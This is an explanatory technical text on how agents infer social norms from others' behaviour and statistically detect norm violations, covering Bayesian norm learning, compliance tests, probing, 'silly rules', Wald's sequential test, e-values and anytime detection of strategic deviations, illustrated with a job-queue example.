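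In the first experiment, a newcomer watched three experienced agents for 300 time steps and adopted any norm whose probability reached 0.95. When the others followed five norms, the newcomer had adopted 25% of them after 75 steps and 83% by the end. Earlier methods that learn habits by trial and error needed millions of steps. But the share of the newcomer's adopted norms that the others actually followed fell from 47% to 32%, or about four of roughly thirteen by the end. When the others followed only one norm, that share was 6%.

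One cause was updating each rule separately. A rule about rivers that are more than 30% dirty also covers rivers that are more than 40% dirty, so the same cleaning supports both. A joint calculation could account for one rule already explaining the cleaning, but separate updates count it as full evidence for each. An observer that judges others by too many norms will report violations of rules that nobody holds, whereas a learner that only obeys them gives up some freedom.

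With all five norms in force in the simulation, the group's total reward kept rising and few apple fields dried out, whereas without them the fields dried out quickly. The obligations to clean the river helped more than the limits on picking apples. Three of the four agents knew the norms from the start, so this result is mostly evidence for the value of having norms, and weaker evidence for the value of learning them.

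Oldenburg and Tan also tested whether norms survive when their followers die. Six agents lived for a fixed number of steps, and a novice with the same role replaced each one that died. Over three generations, a ban on picking too many apples survived even with lifespans of 50 steps, while obligations did not survive reliably with lifespans of 600 steps.

Obligations applied only to particular roles, so a novice often had only one agent to learn from. Agents also chose again every ten steps which uncertain norms to follow, and sometimes abandoned an obligation halfway through. Others then saw fewer completed obligations and became less confident that the norm existed, so they followed it less often too. Eventually the whole group forgot obligations that some members had once been certain of.

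The same feedback can create norms. Three agents that started with no norms came to agree on several, many of them useless. When an agent suspected that a norm existed, it sometimes tried obeying it, and the others took this as evidence for the norm. In such a group, widespread belief in a norm is weak evidence that anyone knew of it before the agents began learning.

### When most agents break the norm

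If few agents respect a norm, the group behaves much as it would without one. Suppose the observer meets a series of strangers in the queue, once each, and all of them ran last. If everyone complies with "ran last yields", 95% of them yield. If 80% ignore the rule, 67% yield, compared with 60% if there is no rule. The observer needs an average of about nine contests to reach odds of 20 to 1 in favour of the norm if everyone complies, and about 290 if 80% ignore it.

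Even this assumes that the observer knows how rare compliance is. If it wrongly believes that 80% of agents comply, it expects 88% of them to yield. When only 67% yield, that is closer to the 60% it would expect with no norm, so after about 21 contests it puts the odds at 20 to 1 against the norm, even though the norm exists. An observer that assumes shared normativity runs the same risk, because that assumption includes a high rate of compliance. It can avoid the error by treating the compliance rate as unknown, but then it is very hard to distinguish a rule that few agents follow from no rule at all.

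Sanctions can reveal the norm even when agents ignore it. When agents ignored the norms 60% of the time, the learner built by Cranefield and colleagues had a precision of 62% and a recall of 81% after 20 observations. When agents always ignored them, the figures were 57% and 74%. The agents' routes held no information in that last case, so the learner's success came from the sanctions. That success depended on a society that punishes nearly every violation of rules that nobody respects. Such rules are no longer norms in the sense of rules that members mostly follow, though a newcomer would still want to know about them. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *NormGym* that language models learned little from the sanctions other agents received.

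### When two groups follow different norms

Suppose half the agents in the queue follow "ran last yields" and the other half follow "shorter job first". An observer that allows for only one norm will favour the rule with more followers among the agents it has seen and class the rest as non-compliant, even though every agent may be following a rule faithfully.

The mismatch lowers the agents' earnings even without suspicion. If job length has nothing to do with who ran last, the two rules disagree on about half the slots. In those slots, either both agents make a claim and the queue jams, or both wait. Apart from slips, a mixed pair earns a combined 1.5 per slot instead of 3.

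The observer can treat each counterpart's group as another unknown and learn a norm for each group. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) surveys ways of finding such groups, including clustering agents by how they behave and by whom they move with. But splitting agents into groups leaves fewer agents to learn each norm from, the same shortage that made role-specific obligations hard to pass on.

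An observer that knows the other side follows a different norm still has to decide which one to use. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) studies this problem in games with several good outcomes that the players rank differently. In one game, two players each choose between two options and get nothing unless they match. Matching on the first option gives 4 to one player and 1 to the other, and matching on the second gives 2 to each. A player that wants the largest total picks the first option, and a player that wants the worse-off player to do as well as possible picks the second. Both principles are impartial, but two players that hold different ones choose different options and get nothing.

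Stastny and colleagues trained pairs of agents together and then matched them with partners from other training runs. In games with one obvious way to cooperate, such as the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, the new pairs typically cooperated. In games with competing good outcomes, performance dropped a little when both agents had learned the same principle and a lot when they had learned different ones. In a coin-collecting game, an agent trained to punish defection sometimes punished a partner that was only following another impartial principle, a false alarm caused by using the wrong norm.

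Their remedy is a norm-adaptive policy, which can follow different norms depending on what has happened so far. The agent holds a set of acceptable principles. When its partner departs from the current principle, the agent first checks whether the partner is following a different one. If so, the agent chooses again from its own set. It punishes only if it detects defection. In the repeated version of the matching game, coordination failed only when the two agents' sets had no principle in common. These agents had an easier task than most real observers because they knew each other's rewards and a programmer had written the list of principles.

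Flexibility also has a disadvantage, because an agent that accepts either principle will end up following the one that its stubborn partner prefers. But refusing to adapt doesn't help, as an argument in the appendix of Stastny and colleagues' paper implies. If each norm is an equilibrium, meaning that no agent can gain by departing from it alone, then an agent that keeps to its own norm while its partner keeps to another earns no more than it would have by adopting the partner's.

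A tolerant observer in the queue also risks missing a counterpart that switches rules to suit itself. The counterpart claims the slot when it has the shorter job, as if following "shorter job first", and claims it again after the observer has run, as if following "ran last yields". Each claim is legitimate under one of the rules, so an observer that judges every contest separately will never object. But neither rule permits both claims if the counterpart had run last before the first claim and has the longer job at the second. An observer that requires one rule to explain the whole record, and starts with a 0.8 probability of compliance, will put the probability of non-compliance at 0.91 after three such pairs of claims.

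## How can an agent detect a violation it did not anticipate?

A counterpart may break the norm in a way that the observer did not include among its hypotheses. For example, the observer mistook the agent that yields in 85% of contests for a compliant one. Over 40 contests, that agent typically refuses six times, while a compliant agent has only a 1.4% chance of refusing six or more times.

That 1.4% is a p-value, the probability, if the null hypothesis is true, of a result at least as extreme as the one observed. It depends only on π₀, so the observer can calculate it without describing any other way the counterpart might behave. Statisticians call this model criticism, which means checking whether a given model could plausibly have produced the data. Model selection instead ranks several models, as the posterior does. An observer can plan with the posterior and use the p-value to check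 whether even its best hypothesis fits the record.

Counting refusals works here because π₀ gives the same probabilities in every contest, but it fails when the norm requires different actions in different situations. Suppose the observer also records slots where it ran last, so the counterpart is entitled to claim them. If the two situations are equally common, a compliant counterpart yields 95% of the time when it should yield and 5% of the time when it is entitled to claim, or half the time overall. An agent that tosses a coin for every slot also yields half the time, so the total number of yields does not distinguish the two, even though the coin-tosser refuses half the time when it should yield.

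### A test that simulates compliance

*Are You Doing What I Think You Are Doing?* (Albrecht and Ramamoorthy, 2019) describes a test for policies whose probabilities change with the history. The user supplies a policy to test, here π₀, and a score that measures how well a sequence of actions fits it. One score in the paper divides the probability of each observed action by the probability of the most likely action in that situation, then averages the results. In the queue, following the norm scores 1 and doing the opposite scores 0.05. A compliant counterpart averages about 0.95 and the coin-tosser about 0.53.

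To decide how low a score must be before it counts against the counterpart, the observer simulates compliant behaviour alongside the real interaction:

1. After each real action, the observer draws an action from π₀, given the real history up to that point, and adds it to a reference sequence.
2. It builds a further set of simulated sequences, such as 50, in the same way.
3. It subtracts the reference sequence's score from the real sequence's score at every point in the record so far, and averages the differences. This average is the test statistic.
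4. It calculates the same statistic for each simulated sequence in place of the real one, which shows how much the statistic varies when π₀ is true.
5. It fits a curve to the simulated values and rejects π₀ if the real value lies far enough from the curve's peak.

The curve is a skew-normal distribution, a bell curve with an extra parameter that lets it lean to one side. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy show that the statistic's fluctuations approach an ordinary bell curve as the record grows. But after ten actions, the distribution can still be too lopsided for an ordinary bell curve to fit well.

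They approximate the p-value by dividing the curve's height at the real value by its height at the peak, and they reject when this ratio is below 0.01. Strictly, a p-value is an area under the tail of the curve. On an ordinary bell curve, a height ratio of 0.01 corresponds to a tail area of about 0.0024, so each check is stricter than the 0.01 threshold suggests.

### How well it worked

Albrecht and Ramamoorthy first tried the test on agents that ignore the past and choose actions using a new set of random probabilities at every step. They simulated 1,000 interactions of 10,000 steps each, and repeated this with 2, 10 and 20 available actions. The hypothesis was the agent's true policy in half of the interactions and an unrelated random policy in the other half. Accuracy was the share of steps at which the test gave the right verdict.

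With suitable scores, accuracy was often close to 100%, and it did not fall as the number of actions rose. One score, which compares how often the agent took each action with how often the policy predicts it on average, rarely exposed a wrong hypothesis when used alone. Over a long record, all of these random agents take each action about equally often, so the score can't distinguish them, just as counting yields fails in the queue. Adding either of the other scores solved the problem, though one of the pairs needed much more evidence when there were more actions. Fifty simulated sequences were enough, and even ten gave an average accuracy of 90%. Each update took less than 10 milliseconds.

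These agents are hard to distinguish in one respect, because every action is always possible and none depends on earlier moves. But two unrelated random policies differ at almost every step, so evidence against the wrong one keeps accumulating. An agent that complies except in rare circumstances would take longer to detect. The accuracy figures are averages over steps, so they don't give the chance that a compliant agent is ever rejected. That chance grows when the observer checks a p-value after every action.

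### What a rejection means

Rejecting π₀ means only that the record doesn't fit π₀, which can happen without any serious violation. Suppose the counterpart slips in 6% of contests instead of 5%. After 10,000 contests it will have refused about 600 times, whereas π₀ predicts 500, give or take about 22. The test would reject π₀, even though most observers would call the counterpart compliant. An observer that can tolerate a slip rate of up to 10% should use "the slip rate is at most 10%" as its null hypothesis.

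A spotless record can also lead Albrecht and Ramamoorthy's test to reject the hypothesis that a counterpart follows the norm but fails to yield 5% of the time. Such a counterpart has only about a 1 in 29,000 chance of yielding in all of 200 contests, and in this test a surprisingly high score counts against the hypothesis, as does a low one. That makes sense for checking whether a model is exactly right, but an observer looking for violations should reject the hypothesis only when the score is low.

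To run the test, the observer must also be able to calculate what π₀ predicts. If the norm lets an agent with an urgent job keep the slot, and only the counterpart knows which of its jobs are urgent, the observer may not be able to tell whether a refusal is legitimate. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy let the observer include a guess about such private information in the hypothesis, but their method doesn't cover private information that varies at random.

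They recommend combining p-values with other evidence. After repeated rejections, an agent could look for a better hypothesis or fall back on a safe default, which in the queue might mean renting the other machine.

### Situations that never arise

The test did less well with agents that react to what others do. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy ran ten interactions of 10,000 steps in each of 78 two-player, two-action games. The players were decision trees, neural networks, or a mixed class called leader-follower-trigger agents. Accuracy was generally good when the hypothesis was true but mixed when it was false, where changing the scores made no difference.

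The error went undetected because the observer never saw the behaviour that would have exposed it. Each branch of a decision tree specifies how the agent responds to a particular sequence of the other player's moves. If the other player never makes those moves, the agent never uses that branch. A hypothesis that is wrong only about the unused branches therefore correctly predicts everything that happens, however long the interaction lasts.

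The queue has the same problem. Suppose a counterpart yields properly when the observer claims its slot at once, but takes the slot whenever the observer is slow. An observer that always claims promptly will record only compliance. One that is slow in one contest out of 500 will see the violation once every 500 contests on average.

Albrecht and Ramamoorthy repeated the experiment with the other player acting at random to explore more of each agent's behaviour. Accuracy on false hypotheses improved significantly, especially for decision trees. It stayed relatively low for neural networks, partly because two different networks can have almost identical action probabilities. The observer then needs far more evidence to tell them apart, but confusing them also matters less.

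### Probing on purpose

An observer can create the situations it wants to learn about instead of acting at random. *Inferring Adversarial Intent with Automated Exploratory Behaviors*, from the Carnegie Mellon Robotics Institute, describes a project at the university that aimed to have robots do this. A robot would choose actions that affect another agent's behaviour to test its guesses about the agent's goals more quickly than by watching. The description gives aims but no results.

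One way to choose a probe is to calculate its expected information, the average amount by which the counterpart's response would reduce the observer's uncertainty. The usual unit is the bit. An observer that puts the probability of compliance at 0.8 has 0.72 bits of uncertainty, and a certain one has none. The table uses the noisy-planner model of the queue, in which a compliant agent attaches a penalty of 2.54 to breaking the norm and a non-compliant agent attaches none:

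| Counterpart's net benefit from yielding | Expected information (bits) | Observer's average payoff from claiming |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.005 | 1.99 |
| 0.41 | 0.11 | 1.76 |
| −1 | 0.16 | 1.43 |
| −3 | 0.08 | 0.64 |

The best probe is a contest where the counterpart would lose a moderate amount by yielding, because compliant and non-compliant agents mostly act alike when that loss is very small or very large. The contest where the counterpart would lose 3 by yielding also involves a substantial loss for the observer, which would have earned 1 by waiting.

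This calculation requires a specific alternative to π₀, which the observer doesn't have for a violation it hasn't thought of. It can instead try situations that are rare in its record, particularly those where the counterpart would benefit from breaking the norm. Acting at random also requires no alternative, but it rarely triggers violations that depend on a long sequence of moves. If the counterpart misbehaves only after the observer makes five particular choices in a row, with two options each time, random choices produce that sequence once in 32 attempts on average. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy note that more systematic exploration requires heavy computation. It also restricts the hypotheses to simple forms, such as machines with a fixed response in each of a limited number of states.

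Random action lowers earnings in the queue because it breaks the norm. If the counterpart always does what the norm requires and the observer chooses at random, half the slots end in a jam or go unused, and the pair's combined earnings fall from 3 per slot to 1.5. Randomising in only one slot in ten cuts the loss to 0.15 per slot, but the observer then learns more slowly.

Breaking the norm can also lead the counterpart to break it too. *Why people follow rules* (Gächter, Molleman and Nosenzo, 2025) shows how this might happen even without retaliation. In one experiment, participants moved a circle across a screen and lost money for every second they took. The instructions told them to wait at a red light, but nobody enforced the rule, and breaking it harmed no one. On their second attempt, 77% of those who acted alone waited, compared with 55% of those who saw the recorded moves of six people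 jumping the light. Those who saw others break the rule were also more likely to break it later, when they were alone again.

If the observer's probe breaks the norm, the counterpart may break it in response, and the observer can't tell whether the counterpart would have done so unprovoked. Probes that the norm permits avoid most of this risk. For example, the observer can delay a claim it is entitled to make, or claim its turn when the counterpart has a moderately urgent job. Either probe may lose the observer a slot, but neither gives the counterpart a grievance.

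### Changing the counterpart's partners

An observer can also watch how the counterpart treats other agents. In *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, Villin and Dimitrakakis (2026) use this to separate what an agent wants for itself from how much it cares about others. In their model, an agent's total reward is its own reward plus λ times the average reward of the other agents in its group, where λ is the agent's level of altruism. An agent with λ = 0 is selfish, one with λ = 1 gives others' welfare as much weight as its own, and one with a negative λ prefers others to do badly.

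If an agent gives up d by yielding and its partner gains g, its net benefit from yielding is λg − d, where λ is the weight it gives to its partner's gain. If it yields 60% of the time to a partner that gains 2, the softmax rule gives a net benefit of 0.41. This could mean that it cares about its partner, or that it doesn't want the slot. If it yields only 40% of the time to another partner, which gains 1, the net benefit is 0.81 lower, so λ is 0.81 and d is 1.22. A second partner that also gained 2 would not have distinguished these two explanations.

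Villin and Dimitrakakis prove a similar result for longer games in which the observer doesn't know anyone's rewards in advance. In a game with n players, n + 1 agents are enough to recover each agent's altruism exactly and its own rewards up to a constant, provided that each agent appears in two groups whose members behave differently enough. The proof assumes that the observer knows the agents' policies and that these form an equilibrium with some randomness. In practice, the observer has to estimate the policies from a limited record.

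In simulations of random three-player games, the best method's altruism error fell from 0.352 when it observed one group to 0.024 when it observed four, with the same total amount of data. Random guessing scores 1 on this scale. Another method improved only from 0.059 to 0.040, so the benefit of observing more groups depends on how the observer draws its inferences. In a cooking game with three chefs who worked in pairs, observing all three pairs instead of one reduced the best method's error from 0.076 to 0.008.

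Villin and Dimitrakakis used the inferred rewards to build artificial partners for the chefs in that game and set how altruistic each partner should be. An earlier method, which had learned from a single pair, inferred the chefs' motives incorrectly. As a result, raising the partner's intended altruism didn't help the chef and sometimes made things worse.

An agent can yield out of altruism, to comply with a norm, or both. If it also attaches a penalty c to breaking the norm, its net benefit from yielding becomes λg − d + c. Changing partners reveals λ but does not separate c from d, so the observer still needs to compare situations the norm covers with situations it doesn't. The model also assumes that agents know one another's rewards and are equally altruistic towards everyone. An agent that yields only to those who have yielded to it violates the second assumption.

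### Rules that exist mainly to be followed

Serious violations may be too rare for an observer to learn whether a group enforces its norms. *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield, 2018) argues that groups can get this information from "silly rules". When an agent follows a silly rule, no other agent gets a direct material benefit, as they would from an important rule such as a ban on speeding. Unlike conventions such as taking turns in a queue, silly rules also don't solve a coordination problem.

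One example comes from an ethnographic study of the Awá, hunter-gatherers in Brazil. Awá men spend four or more hours a day making and repairing arrows, and they use only dark feathers. Over nine foraging trips, the ethnographers counted 402 arrows carried and nine used. One man made overlong arrows with bright feathers. The others mocked him, and he didn't socialise with the rest of the village. The colour of his feathers harmed no one, but the reaction showed that the group noticed deviations and responded to them.

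Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated groups of 100 agents, some of whom always punish violations they witness while the rest never do. In each interaction, an outsider obeys a rule only if a bystander from the group is a punisher. When the rule is important, the potential victim gains 1 if the outsider obeys and loses 1 if it doesn't. When the rule is silly, the victim neither gains nor loses, but everyone still sees whether the bystander is a punisher. Agents benefit from membership only if more than half of the members are punishers, and they leave for good once they no longer expect to benefit.

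Silly interactions add to the important ones instead of replacing them. If 90% of interactions concern silly rules, members observe nine silly interactions for every important one. Suppose the true share of punishers is 60%. After 20 important interactions, an estimate of that share based on those alone has a standard error of 11 percentage points. Including the 180 silly interactions reduces the standard error to 3.5 points.

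The extra information from silly rules helped when members became unsure whether others would punish violations, even though 60% still would. About 75% of the groups with 90% silly rules survived for 250 time steps, with an average of 50 members. Groups with fewer silly rules lost most of their members before they stabilised, if they survived at all. When the true share of punishers fell to 40%, which made membership no longer worthwhile, groups with many silly rules broke up sooner.

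These benefits depended on a low signalling cost, because punishers incurred it in every interaction to show they were willing to punish. When members already had accurate beliefs, silly rules added to this cost without providing useful information. At a signalling cost of 0.02 per interaction, groups with mostly silly rules collapsed quickly, while those with the fewest silly rules kept their size.

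Silly rules can also help agents learn to punish violations by giving them practice. Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2020), in *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement*, trained agents to gather berries, one type of which was poisonous after a delay. An agent that ate a forbidden berry changed colour, and others earned a reward for punishing it. Groups that also had a taboo on a harmless berry ate less poison and were less likely to relapse into punishing innocent agents, but their total reward was higher only in the middle of training. Because the colour change identified violators automatically, the experiment doesn't test whether extra rules help agents infer who broke a rule.

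### Does cheap compliance predict costly compliance?

Whether an agent follows a silly rule can be good evidence about that agent, because self-interest doesn't explain compliance. Suppose the agents in the queue must add a particular tag to their log entries, and the tag neither helps nor harms anyone. In the noisy-planner model, an agent with no regard for norms adds the tag half the time, and one with a penalty of 2.54 adds it 93% of the time. Each tag multiplies the odds that the agent follows norms by 1.85, and each missing tag divides them by 6.8. This is much stronger evidence than seeing the counterpart yield when yielding was already in its interest.

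However, the calculation assumes that an agent attaches the same penalty to every norm. Similarly, in the simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a member that punishes violations of silly rules always punishes violations of important ones too. But the researchers also point out that when following every rule becomes very burdensome, an agent does better to keep the important rules and compromise on the silly ones. A missing tag during a busy hour may therefore mean that the counterpart is rightly putting the important rules first.

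Even if the penalty is the same for every norm, an observer can't easily tell how large a high penalty is from cases where complying is easy. An agent with a penalty of 5 would add the tag 99.3% of the time, and one with a penalty of 10 would add it 99.995% of the time. The observer would have to watch about 150 entries to expect one omission from the first agent. But if complying reduced their reward by 7, the first agent would comply only 12% of the time and the second 95%.

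Evidence from people suggests that respect for rules carries over to some extent from one task to another. Between 55% and 70% of participants in the baseline experiments by Gächter and colleagues waited at a red light, although waiting cost them about half of their possible earnings. In a separate task, those who waited were more likely to be conditional cooperators, people who cooperate if others do.

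Compliance also depended on how clearly participants saw its cost. When they first had to answer questions about how waiting would affect their earnings, the share who waited fell from 70% to 58%, although the cost was the same. Making violations harmful to others had a smaller effect. When jumping the light cancelled a one-dollar donation to charity, 61% waited, compared with 55% in a matching group without the donation. Different people took part in each version, so these figures don't show whether the same individuals comply both when waiting costs little and when it costs more.

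In *Reading the Room*, a newcomer joined a debate whose other members shared their reasoning only if its messages followed an unstated norm, such as including a certain symbol. A helper language model inferred the norm and edited the newcomer's messages. The helpers often copied members' unenforced personal habits along with the norm. The experimenters then capped messages at 200 words and introduced longer habits, such as opening with a sonnet. With the strongest helper, norm-following fell by more than half. The extra words went to habits that the newcomer could have ignored, but an observer that had seen only the earlier version would have expected much better compliance.

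An observer that will need the counterpart to yield under pressure should therefore test it at gradually higher stakes, starting with contests where the counterpart has little to lose. The observer cannot safely assume that the counterpart will yield at stakes higher than those in the record. In the noisy-planner model, an agent with a penalty of 5 yields 88% of the time when it would lose 3 by yielding, but only 12% of the time when it would lose 7.

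## How long must an agent watch before it can raise an alarm?

An observer in the job queue gets new evidence after every contest and wants to raise an alarm as soon as that evidence is strong enough. An ordinary p-value isn't safe for this. A test at the 1% level has at most a 1% chance of a false alarm if the observer fixes the number of contests in advance and checks once, at the end. If it checks after every contest and rejects compliance the first time the p-value falls to 1%, a run of bad luck at any point can cause a false alarm.

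If the slip rate is 5%, this observer raises the alarm when it counts two refusals in the first three contests, three in the first nine, four in the first 17, and so on. A compliant counterpart has a 0.7% chance of setting off the alarm within three contests, 1.9% within 17 and 2.7% within 37.

The inflation is worse for tests that can reject at every look. For a test at the 5% level, Armitage and colleagues calculated in 1969 that the false-alarm rate is 14.2% after five equally spaced looks, 37.4% after 100 and 53.0% after 1,000, according to the textbook chapter *Sequential Analysis*. With unlimited data the rate can reach 100%, as *Always Valid Inference* (2015) notes, so an observer that never stops checking could eventually accuse every compliant agent. Scientists also check repeatedly when they stop an experiment once the p-value looks good, which *Hypothesis testing with e-values*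 (2024) describes as a key factor in the reproducibility crisis in psychology and medicine.

Medical researchers deal with this by using a stricter significance level at each look. The James Lind Library's *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis* describes a scenario in which ten unadjusted looks raise a 5% error rate to nearly 20%, and a level of 1.07% at each look brings it back to 5%. Later methods let researchers change the number and timing of looks, but the decision to look must not depend on the data. That condition doesn't suit the queue, because the observer will want to look again when something seems wrong. The observer also doesn't know how many contests there will be.

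### Wald's sequential test

The statistician Abraham Wald found a method that lets the observer check after every observation. He described it in a restricted report dated September 1943, because the US National Defense Research Committee wanted to keep it from the enemy until the war was over. The observer multiplies the likelihood ratios of all the actions so far:

Mₜ = [π₁(a₁) / π₀(a₁)] × [π₁(a₂) / π₀(a₂)] × … × [π₁(aₜ) / π₀(aₜ)]

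It rejects compliance when M reaches an upper threshold, accepts compliance when M falls to a lower one, and otherwise continues. For error rates of roughly 1% each, Wald's formulas give thresholds of 99 and 1/99. In the queue, where the ratios are 8 for a refusal and 0.63 for a yield, three refusals in a row are enough to reject compliance and ten yields in a row to accept it. Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz later proved that no test with the same error rates needs fewer observations on average, whichever hypothesis is true.

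Accepting compliance makes sense for a factory inspector who has to pass or fail a batch. An observer that will share the queue indefinitely has less reason to stop watching, so it can drop the lower threshold. *Anytime-valid testing with e-values and confirmatory adaptive designs* (2026) points out that the resulting test is the simplest case of a newer family of tests based on e-values.

### Betting against compliance

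An e-value is a non-negative measure of evidence whose average is at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true. It can be understood as the result of a bet. Suppose a bookmaker offers odds that are fair if the counterpart complies. A bet on "refuse" pays 20 times the stake, because a compliant counterpart refuses one time in 20, and a bet on "yield" pays 1.05 times the stake. The observer starts with 1 unit of money and, before each contest, bets 40% of its money on "refuse" and 60% on "yield", matching the probabilities that a non-compliant counterpart refuses or yields.

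A refusal multiplies the observer's money by 0.40 × 20 = 8, and a yield multiplies it by 0.60 × 1.05, or about 0.63. These multipliers are the likelihood ratios, so the observer's wealth always equals M. If the counterpart complies, the average multiplier is 0.05 × 8 + 0.95 × 0.63 = 1, so the observer can't expect to make money. Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues build a general theory on this idea in *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference* (2022), where a large fortune is evidence that the bookmaker's odds were wrong.

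The guarantee comes from an inequality that Jean Ville published in 1939. If the null hypothesis is true, then for any false-alarm rate α,

P(M ever reaches 1/α) ≤ α

To see why, suppose the observer stops betting when its wealth reaches 100. No stopping rule can make a fair game profitable on average, so its average final wealth is at most 1. If its wealth reached 100 more than 1% of the time, those cases alone would push the average above 1. The observer can therefore check M after every contest, for as long as it likes, and reject compliance once M reaches 100, with at most a 1% chance of ever accusing a compliant counterpart.

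In the queue, M reaches 100 with three refusals in the first six contests, four in the first 12 or five in the first 17. The repeated p-value test needed only four in 17. The new rule's actual false-alarm rate is about 0.5%, below the limit of 1%, because M usually jumps past 100 instead of landing on it. Patra and Jha (2026), in *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees*, found a similar margin in a simulated two-group study with 100 looks. An e-value procedure with a 5% limit gave false positives in 2.2% of studies, while repeated testing at the 5% level gave them in 37.6%.

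The observer can change its bets along the way if it fixes each one before seeing the action and the bet is fair given everything that has happened so far. It can't, for example, choose its stake after seeing a refusal. *Two ways game-theoretic probability can improve data analysis* (2023) warns that Ville's inequality on its own doesn't entitle anyone to change the bets or the later experiments.

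E-values are also easy to combine. *Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection* (2026) gives the example of two laboratories with e-values of 7.3 and 8.7. Their average, 8.0, is a valid e-value however the two results are related, and their product, about 64, is valid if the results are independent. Two observers in the queue who watched the same contests can therefore average their e-values, but multiplying them would count each refusal twice.

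### How fast evidence accumulates

*Anytime Detection of Strategic Deviations in Multi-Agent Systems* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2026) applies this method to agents in repeated games. It develops one test of whether agents follow a specified policy and another of whether their play is consistent with some equilibrium. The policy test uses a separate product M for each agent.

The time this test needs depends on the KL divergence, short for Kullback–Leibler divergence. This is the average log likelihood ratio per observation when the alternative is true:

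KL(π₁ ‖ π₀) = Σ π₁(a) × log[π₁(a) / π₀(a)]

The sum runs over the possible actions, and the logarithm is natural. For a counterpart that yields 60% of the time, it is 0.40 × log 8 + 0.60 × log 0.63, or about 0.556. Log M therefore rises by 0.556 per contest on average, and it has to reach log 100, or 4.6. Gauthier and colleagues prove that, for a threshold b,

average detection time ≤ (log b + C) / KL(π₁ ‖ π₀)

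where C is the size of the largest log likelihood ratio that any single action can produce. It allows for M jumping past the threshold. With b = 100, which limits false alarms to 1%, the bound gives these figures for the queue:

| Share of contests in which the counterpart yields | KL divergence | Upper bound on average detection time |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.556 | 12 contests |
| 80% | 0.140 | 43 contests |
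| 90% | 0.021 | 257 contests |
| 92.5% | 0.006 | 873 contests |

The bound is fairly tight here. Removing C turns it into a lower bound, so the true average for the first counterpart is between 8.3 and 12 contests. Any single case can take much longer.

Small deviations take far longer to detect because their KL divergence shrinks with the square of the deviation. If the counterpart yields 92.5% of the time instead of 90%, the gap between it and a compliant agent halves, and the detection time more than triples. But small deviations also do less harm per contest. In 257 contests, the counterpart that yields 90% of the time refuses about 26 times, only 13 more than a compliant one would.

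Evidence accumulates only when the norm applies. Gauthier and colleagues account for this by dividing the game into states, such as who ran last, and averaging the KL divergence across them, weighted by how often each state occurs. If only a fifth of slots are contests and both policies act alike in the others, the 12 contests take about 60 slots. Their proof for games with states assumes that each state's probability doesn't depend on what happened before. In most games it does, so the bound generally needs a further constant. The constant matters less as the threshold rises, and the queue calculation in the table doesn't need it.

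An observer that tolerates a slip rate of up to 10% can use the same test with 10% as the compliant rate. A refusal then multiplies M by 4 and a yield multiplies it by 0.67. The average multiplier is 1 for a counterpart that slips 10% of the time and below 1 for one that slips less, so the 1% guarantee holds for both. For a counterpart that yields 60% of the time, the bound on the wait rises from 12 contests to 19.

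### When the deviation is unknown

The test is valid for any choice of π₁, but a bad choice can make it useless. Suppose the observer chooses π₁ on the assumption that non-compliant agents yield in 60% of contests. Against the earlier counterpart that yields in 85%, for which the posterior wrongly favored compliance, M will tend to shrink and will probably never reach 100.

The observer can instead split its money among several bets, such as half on the hypothesis that the counterpart yields 60% of the time and half on the hypothesis that it yields 90% of the time. Its total wealth is then the average of the two products, which is still an e-value. Gauthier and colleagues show that such a mixture adds at most log(1/w) to the numerator of the bound, where w is the share of money on the true alternative. When w is one half, the bound rises from 12 contests to 13 for the 60% counterpart and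 from 257 to 290 for the 90% one.

The mixture also detects the counterpart that yields 85% of the time, although neither bet describes it correctly. The log of the 90% bet's value grows by about 0.058 per contest, so the same argument gives an average detection time of at most 103 contests. The observer's bets have to cover the range of plausible deviations, but they don't have to include the exact one. The observer can still miss a violation that none of its bets comes close to, such as refusing only when the observer is slow.

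### A test that uses payoffs

The other test doesn't need to know what policy the agents should follow. It asks whether they are in a Nash equilibrium, where no agent gains by changing its behaviour alone. Gauthier and colleagues scale payoffs to lie between 0 and 1 and, after each round, compare what an agent earned with what an alternative action would have earned against the same moves by the others:

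Xₜ = payoff from the action taken − payoff from the alternative

Eₜ = 1 − λXₜ

In an equilibrium, X can't be negative on average, so E is an e-value. λ, which is between 0 and 1, sets how much the observer bets. The observer multiplies the values of E over time, keeping a separate product for every alternative action of every agent. To keep the chance of any false alarm at α, it sets the threshold to the number of products divided by α. With two agents that have two actions each, and α at 1%, the threshold is 400.

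If an agent could gain at least η per round by switching to the alternative, the best λ against the least favourable distribution of payoffs is η itself. The observer rarely knows η, so it can spread its money evenly over all values of λ. The average detection time is then at most

12 × [log b + log(4/η) + log(3/2)] / η²

In the queue, halving the payoffs gives 0 for a jam, 0.5 for waiting while the other runs and 1 for running. If the observer always claims its turn, a counterpart that refuses to yield earns 0 instead of the 0.5 it would get by yielding. Accidental refusals lose the same amount, so a compliant counterpart that slips 5% of the time loses 0.025 per contest on average. It therefore isn't quite in equilibrium, and the test would eventually reject it.

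Gauthier and colleagues allow for approximate equilibria by adding the tolerated loss to X. With an allowance of 0.025 and λ set to 1, a refusal multiplies the observer's wealth by 1.475 and a yield multiplies it by 0.975. If the observer tracks only this one alternative and keeps the threshold at 100, it needs 33 to 36 contests on average to detect a counterpart that yields 60% of the time, compared with at most 12 for the likelihood-ratio test. The general formula, with η = 0.2 and no allowance, gives about 2,400, which shows how loose a bound can be when it covers every possible distribution of payoffs.

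Two agents can also be in equilibrium while one of them breaks the norm. Suppose the observer always waits and the counterpart always claims the slot. Neither can do better by changing alone, since two claims or two waits earn nothing. The payoff test therefore detects no problem, even though the counterpart breaks the norm each time it claims the slot after running last.

The test can also flag agents that have done nothing wrong. Gauthier and colleagues simulated 20 players of rock-paper-scissors, each with a payoff equal to its average result against all the others. Fifteen chose each move equally often, as the equilibrium requires, and five played rock 60% of the time. Most of the alarms were about the 15, because the other players' extra rock meant they could have earned more by playing paper. The test was correct that the group was out of equilibrium, but an observer that punished the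 flagged players would mostly have punished the wrong ones.

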